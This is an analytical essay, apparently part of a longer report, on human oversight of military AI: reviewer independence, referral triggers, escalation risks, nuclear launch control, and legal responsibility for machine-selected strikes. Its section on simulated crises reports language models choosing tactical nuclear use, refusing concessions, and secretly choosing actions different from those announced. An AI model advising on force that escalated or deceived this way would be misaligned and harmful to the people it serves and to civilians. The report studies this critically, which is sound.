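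An easier way to keep reviewers somewhat independent is to have them write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this with 150 Spanish volunteers, who judged whether defendants were guilty with help from an AI that made errors. Wrong advice led to more mistakes when volunteers saw it before making their own judgement. The effect probably carries over to some military tasks, such as identifying a vehicle in a photograph. The method is harder to use when software chooses which photographs people see.

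The evidence that a manageable workload helps people challenge machines is fairly strong in the laboratory and weaker in the field. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as they did for the crew of the Vincennes during a gun battle. But Minab shows that having time is not enough. The compound was a fixed site that analysts could have studied for years, yet nobody used that time to pass on what one of them had already found.

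The evidence on training is mixed. The West Point results are promising, but the cadets also differed from the public in selection, skill and the year they took the test. Parasuraman and Manzey's review is pessimistic. The content of the training probably matters more than the amount. The Patriot crew in Kuwait were fully trained and had learned to recognise threats, but they also needed practice with false alarms. A simulator could give reviewers that practice by showing them convincing mistakes as rarely as they would see them in service.

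Permission to refuse has the weakest evidence, although it may matter a great deal. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork after he had avoided a possible catastrophe, and a junior officer could easily conclude from this that it is safer to pass an alarm on. On the Vincennes, someone was free to suggest that the aircraft was a commercial flight, but the suggestion did not stop the attack. None of these experiments tested what happens when a reviewer has to contradict a commander as well as a computer. (Whether commanders are liable for tolerating poor review is a legal question.)

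Armies could use the test with planted mistakes to find out which of these remedies work. They could give some reviewers a second source, a shorter queue or a one-click refusal, and compare how many mistakes each group catches. They would also need to count how many sound targets each group rejects, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every mistake.

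## When a decision should pass upward, and when machine decisions widen a conflict

A reviewer who doubts a target can refuse it, but some doubts need an answer from someone with more authority. Referring a question upward usually slows events down, and conflicts often escalate because nothing slowed them down. Referral and escalation both become issues when a machine makes a small decision, such as firing at one radar, that in effect decides something only a government may decide, such as whether to start a war.

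### What should trigger a referral

An uneasy lieutenant can refer a case without being able to explain why. A machine needs conditions that somebody wrote down beforehand, and five of them cover most of the serious cases:

| Trigger | How well a machine can detect it | Who should receive the case |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about identity | Well, but only if its confidence scores are reliable | Someone with another sensor or source |
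| Expected civilian harm above a limit | Fairly well, if the population data are current | A commander with the authority to accept that much harm |
| A new kind of target | Poorly, because new things can resemble familiar ones | Whoever approved the list of target types |
| A border | Easily, unless someone jams its navigation or the border is disputed | The commander of the operation, or the government |
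| A possible first use of force | Hardly at all from its own sensors | The government, except in immediate self-defence |

The recipients differ because a referral helps only when the person who receives it can add information or authority. A doubt about a target's identity may belong with a sergeant who has a second camera rather than with a general. When the concern is civilian harm, everyone may agree that an attack will probably kill eight people, but someone with the right to accept those deaths for the sake of the target must still decide.

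Attacking a new kind of target can require a senior commander's decision even when the attack is lawful and unlikely to harm anyone. A force that has spent a month hitting ammunition depots changes the war when it hits its first power station. If a senior commander then approves attacks on power stations in general, they no longer count as a new kind of target, though later attacks on them may still need referral for other reasons.

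Of the conditions for passing a decision upward, first use of force is the hardest to automate. A tracking radar gives off the same signal in peace and in war, so somebody has to tell the machine whether fighting has begun. If nobody has, or the link is down, the machine should default to peacetime.

### Why referrals go wrong

A machine can refer a case to a human only if it detects that the case is unusual. Image classifiers often assign an unfamiliar object to the nearest category they were trained on. If a relief agency starts carrying food in old army lorries, the software may classify them as army lorries and not refer the decision to anyone.

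Engineers can set the machine to refer cases more readily, but senior officers then have more to review. Suppose it handles 1,000 sightings a day, of which 20 need a senior decision. At one setting it refers 16 of the 20, along with 49 ordinary cases. At a more cautious setting it refers 19, along with 196 ordinary cases. If each referral takes 15 minutes to review, the first setting creates about 16 hours of work a day and the second about 54, so catching three more serious cases takes more than three times the staff. The share of referrals that need a senior decision also falls from about a quarter to less than a tenth. Officers who find nothing unusual in nine cases out of ten will probably review the next one less carefully.

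An enemy who learns which cases are referred to commanders can deliberately create more of them, for example by parking a fake ambulance beside every launcher. Commanders can reduce the load by making one decision for each type of case, valid for a limited period, instead of deciding every case separately. This is safe only if the cases really are alike, and they may not be, because one of the ambulances could be real.

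The person who receives a referral also starts without context. An operator may have watched a compound for six hours, while the colonel gets a paragraph about it. Doubt tends to disappear as reports move up the chain of command. "60 per cent likely to be hostile" on the operator's screen can become "probably hostile" in a message and "hostile" in the summary that reaches a minister. A good referral therefore separates what the sensors detected from what anyone concluded. It also states the deadline for an answer and what will happen if none comes, because a minister may otherwise assume the machine will wait.

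### A radar lock near a disputed border

In an invented example, an armed drone is patrolling its own side of a disputed border when a radar 30 kilometres away, on the other side, stops scanning the sky and holds its beam on the drone. Pilots call this a radar lock, and it often comes before a missile. The standing US rules allow a unit to defend itself against an actual attack or against hostile intent, meaning an imminent threat of force. If the drone may treat a lock as hostile intent, it can fire a missile at the radar.

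A lock can mean much less than that, because crews may lock on to aircraft to practise or to intimidate. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of locking its fire-control radar on to a Japanese patrol aircraft. Nobody fired, but South Korea denied the accusation and the two governments argued about it for years.

A missile that averages 750 metres a second would take 40 seconds to reach the drone, which sets the pace for the first two steps:

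| Who decides | Question | Time available | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone | How to avoid a missile | 40 seconds | Turn away, dive, release decoys, alert the operator |
| The operator | Whether this is an attack, and whether any people are in danger | About 36 seconds | End the patrol, warn crewed aircraft |
| The sector commander | What the other side is doing, and how nearby units should respond | About 10 minutes, until the next patrol comes within range | Hold back patrols, call the other side, raise the alert |
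| The government | Whether the lock was a hostile act, and how the country should answer | Hours or days | Protest, publish the recording, use force |

The drone takes two seconds to match the signal to a known type of radar. It then turns away, dives, releases decoys and alerts the operator. These actions are narrow, urgent and unlikely to hurt anyone, so a machine should take them without the operator's approval. A missile already on its way may well destroy the drone anyway, because at 75 metres a second it covers only three kilometres in 40 seconds.

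The alert reaches the operator with about 36 seconds left. That is too little time to work out the other side's intentions, but enough to check whether any sensor has detected a launch and whether a crewed aircraft is nearby. The operator finds neither, ends the patrol and refers the case to the sector commander.

The commander's staff find that the same radar locked on to six patrols last month without firing, and that the other side announced an exercise this week. The drone's software had none of this information. The commander holds back the next patrol and calls the headquarters across the border. The commander could also put every air defence battery on alert, but the other side might notice and take it for preparation to attack.

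The government hears about the lock within the hour and decides to protest. If a missile had destroyed the drone, ministers would have had a stronger case for using force, but they would still have had time to think. The 40-second deadline applied only to saving the drone, and because nobody was on board, it was no reason to hurry the response to the other side.

Suppose instead that the drone had authority to treat the lock as hostile intent. It fires within seconds and kills the radar's crew. The case still reaches the government, but ministers who should have decided whether to use force must now decide what to do next. Ministers across the border are discussing what looks to them like a deliberate attack.

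If the government keeps this decision, the country may lose the drone, and a neighbour who learns that drones don't shoot back may destroy more of them. The government can respond to such a campaign later, at a time it chooses. But if the drone is escorting an aircraft with 100 people on board, someone has to act within 40 seconds, so the commander should have decided beforehand what escorts may do. Letting them shoot down an incoming missile is much easier to justify than letting them attack the radar, since interception kills nobody across the border.

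International rules for such encounters are also incomplete. A Russian fighter once dumped fuel near an uncrewed aircraft and flew in front of it, which would have violated the US-Russian Incidents at Sea agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2024). After running a wargame with the Hoover Institution, CNAS urged Washington to lead on rules that help US and Chinese drones avoid colliding (Breaking Defense, 2024). Another CNAS report (2024) notes that a rule between two countries may be easier to adopt, while a group of like-minded states can influence those outside it.

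### RAND's wargame

The radar in this example might be automatic too. If one side's software locks on to every aircraft within 30 kilometres, and the other side's drones attack every radar that locks on to them, the first patrol within range starts a battle. Each rule may have looked sensible to the people who approved it. Analysts call the extreme version a "flash war", one of several dangers that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes.

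Inadvertent escalation happens when each side does what it planned without realising how the other will respond. It differs from accidental escalation, which starts with something nobody intended, such as a misfire. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) revisits Cold War thinking about inadvertent escalation to ask whether AI makes it more likely.

The American research organisation RAND ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all relied heavily on AI and uncrewed systems. According to an account published by Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and an American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. Japan and the United States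 then held exercises with their ships' missile defences fully automatic, while China only watched.

Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, which caused the first deaths in the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

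RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate. Escalation seemed less likely when people made the decisions and machines were in the line of fire, as on the American and Japanese side. China had a riskier combination, with machines making more of the decisions and more people in danger. But the safer arrangement also left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves.

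The published moves are clearer evidence of misunderstanding than of the effects of speed. Nobody had to answer the lone destroyer within seconds, and Japan and the United States sank the submarine after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. A slower machine that gave the same baffling advice might have caused the same trouble. This was also a single exploratory game about forces that did not yet exist, so it can show how a conflict might widen but not how likely that is.

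### Language models in simulated crises

Later researchers replaced the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model, chose their moves from a fixed menu. All five models tested showed some escalation, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

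In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on much, but the models were more aggressive in some choices and more sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* tested newer models in longer simulated crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose one that could differ from it. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

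Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear step, the other moved to a less severe action only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Testing it only in open-ended games would have been misleading about how it behaves in a crisis with a deadline.

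Payne's games also included accidents, in which the program replaced a side's chosen action with a more severe one and showed the change only to that side. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The opponent saw the attack but could not know that nobody had chosen it. If the patrol drone fired, the ministers across the border could not know whether a person had chosen to fire either.

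No people played these games, so the 95 per cent figure does not show that models are more willing than humans to use nuclear weapons in the same circumstances. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and some of the briefings encouraged boldness, for example by warning that an opportunity might not come again. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

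League and Dawson (2026), two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players control two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third version, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

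League and Dawson suggest that a game's goals, rather than anything in the models, may cause escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only the goals and the format of the moves. This would give a precise measurement, but only of that model. In a separate set of Napoleonic wargames they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened, which looks more like reciting history than reasoning about it.

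If League and Dawson are right, the finding is only partly reassuring. A military adviser, human or machine, normally works towards a goal, and a government might set one such as "resolve the dispute on our terms". But changing a goal is easier than retraining a model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this, since two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in a wargame taken from an earlier study. Humans should therefore decide how the goal is worded, and someone senior should test how a model responds to it before a crisis.

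### How machines can steady a crisis

Machines may also make a crisis easier to contain, partly because losing one kills nobody. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in return, then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg similarly found that players in wargames responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

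Other researchers are less confident. An article in the Australian military publication The Forge contrasts Lin-Greenberg's findings with a Center for Naval Analyses report that described automated systems as likely to escalate conflicts but offered no empirical cases. The article also cites Jonathan Panter's warning that serious errors may go unnoticed when machines take over human work.

Both sides could be right, because using uncrewed ships and aircraft may make each incident less dangerous but incidents more common. Suppose that shooting down a crewed aircraft leads to war one time in 100, and shooting down a drone one time in 1,000. If countries shoot down 20 drones for every crewed aircraft they would otherwise have shot down, attacks on drones will lead to twice as many wars as attacks on crewed aircraft would have. In RAND's game, China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft that it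 might have left alone if they had carried crews, and the fighting then escalated.

The case that automatic defences steady a conflict is stronger. If a ship shoots down the first missile, its government has no dead sailors to avenge and more time to find out who fired and why. Machines can also show restraint. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in one of Payne's scenarios, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing territory. Two restrained machines may keep a crisis from escalating, but a restrained machine did badly against aggressive ones in Payne's other open-ended games, so a government might not want to rely on a restrained one.

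The wider military situation may matter more than the software. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the effect of AI will depend fundamentally on second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack. A government that trusts those forces can wait for better information even if its computers are warning of an attack. Leaders can also keep machines out of the most delicate situations. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center expect senior American policymakers to limit autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because the weapons could escalate the conflict and the models are hard to understand.

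### Advice on going to war

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, identify two ways AI could become involved in a government's decision to fight. In automated self-defence, a machine's response to a cyberattack or to another drone could amount to starting a war, as in the border example. AI could also advise leaders by predicting what an enemy will do or recommending a response, while the leaders make the formal decision. Developers have reportedly already tested software that predicts attacks, and Erskine and Miller think more direct use of AI in decisions on war is inevitable.

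They worry that leaders will defer to language models because they mistake fluent text for judgement. They argue partly that these models do not really deliberate, which is hard to reconcile with how Payne's models planned deceptions and forecast their opponents' moves. The worry about deference does not depend on whether models deliberate, because automation bias can affect leaders as well as operators.

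Bad advice to start a war is also unusually hard to detect afterwards. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) contrast it with a broken secret code, which becomes apparent when the enemy acts on a message it has read. If software warns that an enemy is about to attack and the government strikes first, nobody will know whether the enemy would have attacked. Past cases are a poor guide because each decision to go to war tends to involve a new enemy.

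If the software fails to predict an attack, everyone can see the mistake when the attack comes, but a false alarm that leads to a first strike may look like a success. Developers who learn only from the visible mistakes would therefore tend to make the software more likely to raise false alarms.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct warnings. Suppose the enemy is about to attack in one crisis out of 100. The software detects nine out of ten such attacks, and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other crises. Only about 15 per cent of its warnings would then be correct, and a government that struck first after every warning would start five or six needless wars for each attack it anticipated.

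Passing the decision upward offers no protection here, because the person receiving the advice is already at the top. The nearest substitute is to consult ministers, legislators or allies with their own sources. Advisers, like target reviewers, could also record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer, and ask what evidence would change that answer. If a warning rests on a single satellite or a single intercepted message, leaders need to know that before they discuss targets.

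### Nuclear launch

More governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch than of almost any other military decision. The United States, Britain and France did so jointly in 2022. On 16 November 2024, meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement between the two rivals was significant, but it is not a treaty and includes no means of inspection.

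The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The provision sets no penalties.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stronger wording for the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act. Its draft would prohibit the use of AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. For other lethal force, the draft would require only "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The nuclear clause was still a proposal in mid-October,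 when the full House had passed its bill but the Senate's had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

These commitments cover the final decision better than the steps before it. The Senate draft doesn't ban AI from nuclear targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill. Another RAND paper points out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people about escalation. If software identifies the attack, estimates how long leaders have to respond and ranks the possible responses, a president may choose between options that all assume the warning is true. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rejected a false alarm in 1983, was useful because he assessed the warning before leaders had to choose a response. A commitment to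 human control should therefore also require people to check the warning against an independent source.

They may not fully cover what happens after the decision either. The RAND paper describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and evade defences by itself, because communicating underwater is difficult. A person could order its launch and be unable to recall it if the war ended the next day. At that speed, a 6,000-kilometre journey takes 60 hours. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but it arrives in about half an hour, so there is much less time for the situation to change.

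The Soviet Union faced the opposite problem when it planned for the death of its leaders. A system called Perimeter, built in the 1980s, would reportedly have passed launch authority down to a few officers in a bunker if the leadership had activated it, sensors had detected nuclear explosions and the links to the general staff had failed. Its designers still left the last step to people, but those officers would have had no one to call and no way to find out what had happened above ground.

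## Who is legally and morally responsible for a delegated decision

If the Soviet Perimeter system had ever launched its missiles, a few officers in a bunker would have made the last decision, and investigators would have known whom to blame. When a machine picks the target, investigators have to look at decisions people made earlier. They would start with Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

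Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to hold off if the expected harm would be excessive. An attack also "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but the treaty does not specify who must cancel or suspend it.

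The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it must still follow customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. The ICRC lists the duty to cancel as customary. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, treats these precautions as binding on every state.

### Who plans or decides

Several delegations at the conference that drafted the protocol disliked the phrase "plan or decide". Switzerland warned that it could burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibility, and Austria, Sweden and others raised similar concerns. Most delegations wanted a single rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make serious decisions about civilians. Jensen, an American law professor, concludes that the phrase covers commanders at every level and the people who develop, review and approve a weapon.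 On this reading there is no accountability gap, because someone always planned or decided.

Jensen also argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must perform it. On this reading, the law would allow a machine to do it if the machine could tell tanks from tractors and weigh civilian harm better than a person. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, took much the same position in 2019, saying that human control can help to protect civilians but should not be "an end in itself".

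The ICRC reads the same words more strictly. In its view, the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make judgements that fit the particular context, and any software they use must leave them able to do so. McFarland (2022) explains in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks* that, in practice, the responsible people need enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does when circumstances change.

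Jensen's best example, which comes from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, is a fighter pilot who bombs a target through cloud. The pilot never sees the target and relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, and air forces regard this as normal. But the example supports the ICRC more than Jensen acknowledges. Before takeoff, a targeting team that includes a lawyer has examined that particular target. When a munition searches a valley for launchers, nobody has examined the particular vehicle it hits, so the software determines whether that vehicle is military.

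Jensen is right that the treaty contains no explicit ban on this, but an army will struggle to show that it did "everything feasible" to verify a target if someone could have looked at a picture of it and nobody did. The same standard applies when people approve the attack. The legal question about the strike on the school in Minab is whether the staff did everything feasible to check the building, and a person's signature would not show that they did.

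Governments still disagree about what human control the law requires. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany think it requires some human control over the choice of targets, while Britain prefers to look at safeguards across a weapon's whole life. The ICRC points out that a UN expert group agreed in 2023 that control is needed to uphold the law. That agreement leaves open how much control is needed and whether a person has to exercise it during the attack.

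### Whether someone must be able to cancel

An attack has to stop if its illegality "becomes apparent", which can happen only if someone is monitoring it. Read literally, the rule would therefore bind careful armies more tightly than careless ones. A speaker at a 2021 roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo (IIHL, 2021) described the duty to take precautions as continuous, sometimes lasting into the attack itself, and said it falls on people with the authority and the practical capability to act. Taken alone, the capability condition would reward an army for building weapons that nobody can recall.

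Article 57 closes most of this loophole elsewhere. It requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and to take feasible precautions in choosing the weapon. If an army has two equally effective munitions and only one has a working link to its operator, it gives up a feasible precaution by picking the other.

Jensen accepts that nobody can recall a shell once it has been fired, but also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence from outside or from their own sensors. Both readings therefore require some way to stop an attack, but they differ on whether a person must be able to use it.

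The treaty implies a working interruption point for some attacks but not for every weapon, and the time a weapon spends in the air seems the best guide to which attacks need one. Little will change on the ground in the 40 seconds a shell takes to land, but a bus may arrive or a unit may surrender while a munition circles for two hours. An army that sends out a munition for that long without a communications link needs a good reason, such as jamming that would defeat any link, and tight limits, such as an area that civilians cannot enter.

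### Judgements people can make in advance

Three rules govern each attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the steps Article 57 lists to limit that harm. They come before the proportionality judgement because nobody can estimate the remaining harm without knowing which steps the attacker will take.

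People can apply parts of each rule to a whole class of attacks:

| Rule | What people can settle in advance | What depends on the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | That warships, tanks and air-defence radars are military by nature | Whether fighters are using a house, or a soldier has surrendered |
| Proportionality | The most civilian harm to accept for a type of target | Who is nearby, and what destroying this target would still achieve |
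| Precautions | Which weapon, fuse, area and hours to use | Whether to warn, wait, pick a safer target or cancel |

Armies can estimate collateral damage before an attack, but the military advantage also changes over time. Destroying a bridge may justify a serious risk to civilians an hour before enemy tanks cross it, but almost none an hour afterwards. A munition programmed to hit the bridge cannot account for this unless someone updates it after the tanks have crossed.

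Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and to presume that a school or house is not in military use. It doesn't set a level of doubt, but software that rates targets by probability needs a threshold. Suppose a program attacks anyone it rates at least 80 per cent likely to be a fighter. If its ratings are accurate, one in five of the people it rates at exactly 80 per cent will be civilians. An officer who would never order soldiers to fire at those odds may have approved them as a software setting.

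Proportionality judgements can also miss the cumulative harm from rare errors. If a weapon misidentifies one target in 50 and each mistake kills four people, the expected toll is 0.08 deaths per attack, which will rarely look excessive. Over 1,000 attacks, the expected toll is 80 deaths. Because the rule applies to each attack separately, a commander could comply every time without anyone weighing the total.

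Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes target selection as a gradual narrowing of candidates, which helps explain what advance approval can cover. If people choose the category and the area, and a machine makes the final selection, people have verified the category but not the target. That may be enough for warships on an empty sea. According to the ICRC's March 2026 position paper, forces have generally used autonomous weapons in such places but are now loosening the limits on where and against what they use them. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023) adds that the people legally responsible must be able to foresee and limit a weapon's effects. Those effects are harder to foresee and limit in crowded surroundings.

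### Reviewing weapons under Article 36

Some of these judgements belong in the review that Article 36 of the protocol requires. A state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Jensen concedes that states do not always observe the duty strictly.

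A review of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on tests. To be 95 per cent confident that the weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake, in conditions like those where it will be used.

A software update may make those 3,000 trials irrelevant. Jensen expects follow-up reviews for weapons that change or learn on the battlefield. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, recommends that Defence publish a rule requiring a new review whenever a decision-support model changes. Its example is the US government's break with Anthropic in February 2026, when a supplier changed while armies were still writing doctrine for such tools.

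Lawyers are still debating whether a change to decision-support software requires another review. A change probably should require one if the software influences whom a force attacks, because a new model can alter an attack as much as a new warhead can, by changing the targets. But a review covers only the uses the reviewers considered, and the commander who uses the weapon remains responsible for the particular attack.

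### One wrongful strike

In an invented case, an army releases a loitering munition over 20 square kilometres of farmland to hunt for rocket launchers. The previous evening's intelligence showed that the villagers had left, but they come back in the morning to repair their irrigation. The munition dives into a lorry loaded with pipes and kills four villagers. The manufacturer had warned in its test report that the software sometimes mistook stacked pipes for launch tubes. An official in the procurement office filed the report but never passed it to the brigade.

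The operator launched the munition where and when the order specified. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional, and the operator thought the fields were empty. The operator could be guilty if they saw the villagers on a camera and decided not to call the munition off. A national military court could punish carelessness as a breach of duty, but this operator was not obviously careless.

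The commander who gave the order also lacked the necessary intent, so a prosecutor might turn to Article 28 of the Rome Statute. It makes commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or report them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) divides command responsibility into a superior's relationship with a subordinate, the superior's knowledge, the duty to prevent or repress, and causation.

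The commander arguably should have known about the pipes, but Article 28 still requires that somebody commit a crime. The operator committed none, and a munition cannot commit one because it has no intentions in the legal sense. Even if the munition counted as the commander's subordinate, there would still be no crime. The "should have known" test therefore does not apply, although it seems to fit this case. The commander's position would be much worse after a fifth lorry of pipes. Many lawyers think that recklessness is enough for some serious breaches of Additional Protocol I, so a national court might convict a commander who knew about the earlier mistakes and kept using the munition.

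The criminal case against the developer looks weak, because the developer gave a warning and designed the software long before the attack, without meaning to help anyone commit a crime. Civil claims do not look promising either. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed a suit that relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 had brought against the government and companies that helped to build Aegis. A developer who had hidden the defect from the army would be at greater risk, mainly of action by the army.

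The state is the easiest party to hold liable, because it answers for what its armed forces do and nobody has to prove that any individual meant harm. However, it is liable only if it breached a legal obligation. The army had the test report and could have checked the fields again that morning, so it probably did not do everything feasible. If there had been no warning, and a check at dawn had found the fields empty, the four deaths might have been a lawful accident for which the state owed nothing.

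Even a liable state may take years to pay, and most victims have no court where they can sue a foreign army. In 1989, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. The two countries settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

The person most at fault may be the official who filed the report, but neither Article 28 nor the usual list of operator, commander, developer and state would lead a prosecutor to that official. Jensen cites a more promising approach from the law professor Laura Dickinson, who calls it administrative accountability. The army can use an inquiry to discipline the official and change how test warnings reach the front, without having to prove criminal intent. This would be the most useful response here if the army is willing to investigate itself.

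### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, whose later work on disrespect bears on the dignity argument, thought that some weapons would leave nobody to blame even in principle. The argument, from the 2007 article *Killer Robots*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. For a death that an autonomous weapon causes, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
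3. We cannot fairly blame the designers for choices they could not predict or control, especially if they warned the army about this.
4. We cannot fairly blame the commander, because the commander's orders no longer determine whom the machine attacks.
5. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody is responsible, and it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow was writing about machines that learn and choose for themselves much more freely than a munition that searches for launchers. Such machines would resemble child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control fully but are not responsible for their actions as adults are.

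One reply, proposed by the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens in 2015, is that a commander or other senior person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. The practical advantage is that anyone asked to sign such a promise has a strong reason to demand better tests. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty, and few people would think justice had been done if a general volunteered to serve a lieutenant's prison sentence.

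Militaries hold commanders to a similar standard when the penalty is losing a post. The study from DKI APCSS gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently hits another ship. The Navy removes her because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. A commander could fairly lose a command over the irrigation lorry on the same basis, but prison for murder would require worse conduct.

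Another reply is that the state remains liable whatever the machine does. This lets victims' families seek compensation and gives governments a financial reason to fix their weapons. It does not fully answer Sparrow, because taxpayers pay and nobody has to admit doing anything wrong.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If a commander can't predict roughly what a weapon will attack, launching it is reckless, and we can blame the commander for that. If the commander can predict it, the deaths that follow are among the risks the commander chose to take. Nobody is to blame only in the rare case where a weapon fails despite honest testing and careful use. Ordinary bombs also go astray when a fin breaks, and we don't conclude that using bombs is always wrong because nobody is to blame for the broken fin. The first premise therefore sets too strict a standard for any weapon.

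A narrower responsibility gap remains when a dozen people each do slightly less than they should and no one's failure is serious enough to punish. The DKI APCSS study attributes such gaps to institutional choices, not to the technology. An army could reduce this gap by naming an officer for each system who must receive every test warning and decide whether units may keep using the system.

### Leaders who disown their decisions

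The main concern in the same study is that leaders will use machines as "moral insulation". A confidence score, a legal check and an approval screen can make an attack feel authorised even though nobody feels they chose it. Senior people can then claim they did not understand or control the system, and the blame falls on whoever pressed the button.

Records give only limited help in assigning responsibility. A log can show that an operator approved a target after four seconds, but it may also make that operator easy to blame when someone else designed a process that allowed only four seconds. The study distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct events, from accountability, which requires a person who has to answer for them.

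The article on The Cove describes a scenario in which an ally's model recommends a strike at 2:47 in the morning, with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise it, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds. The ally's analysts have spent 16 hours on the target, but the commander has never met them and can't fully audit the model. Published Australian doctrine has no settled standard for the decision.

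The article proposes a short script for the legal adviser, which first asks whether the target is lawful based on evidence the unit holds independently of the AI. It also reminds commanders that they can say no. Both are good advice, but whoever decided that 16 hours of preparation should end in a 90-second review shares responsibility with the person conducting the review.

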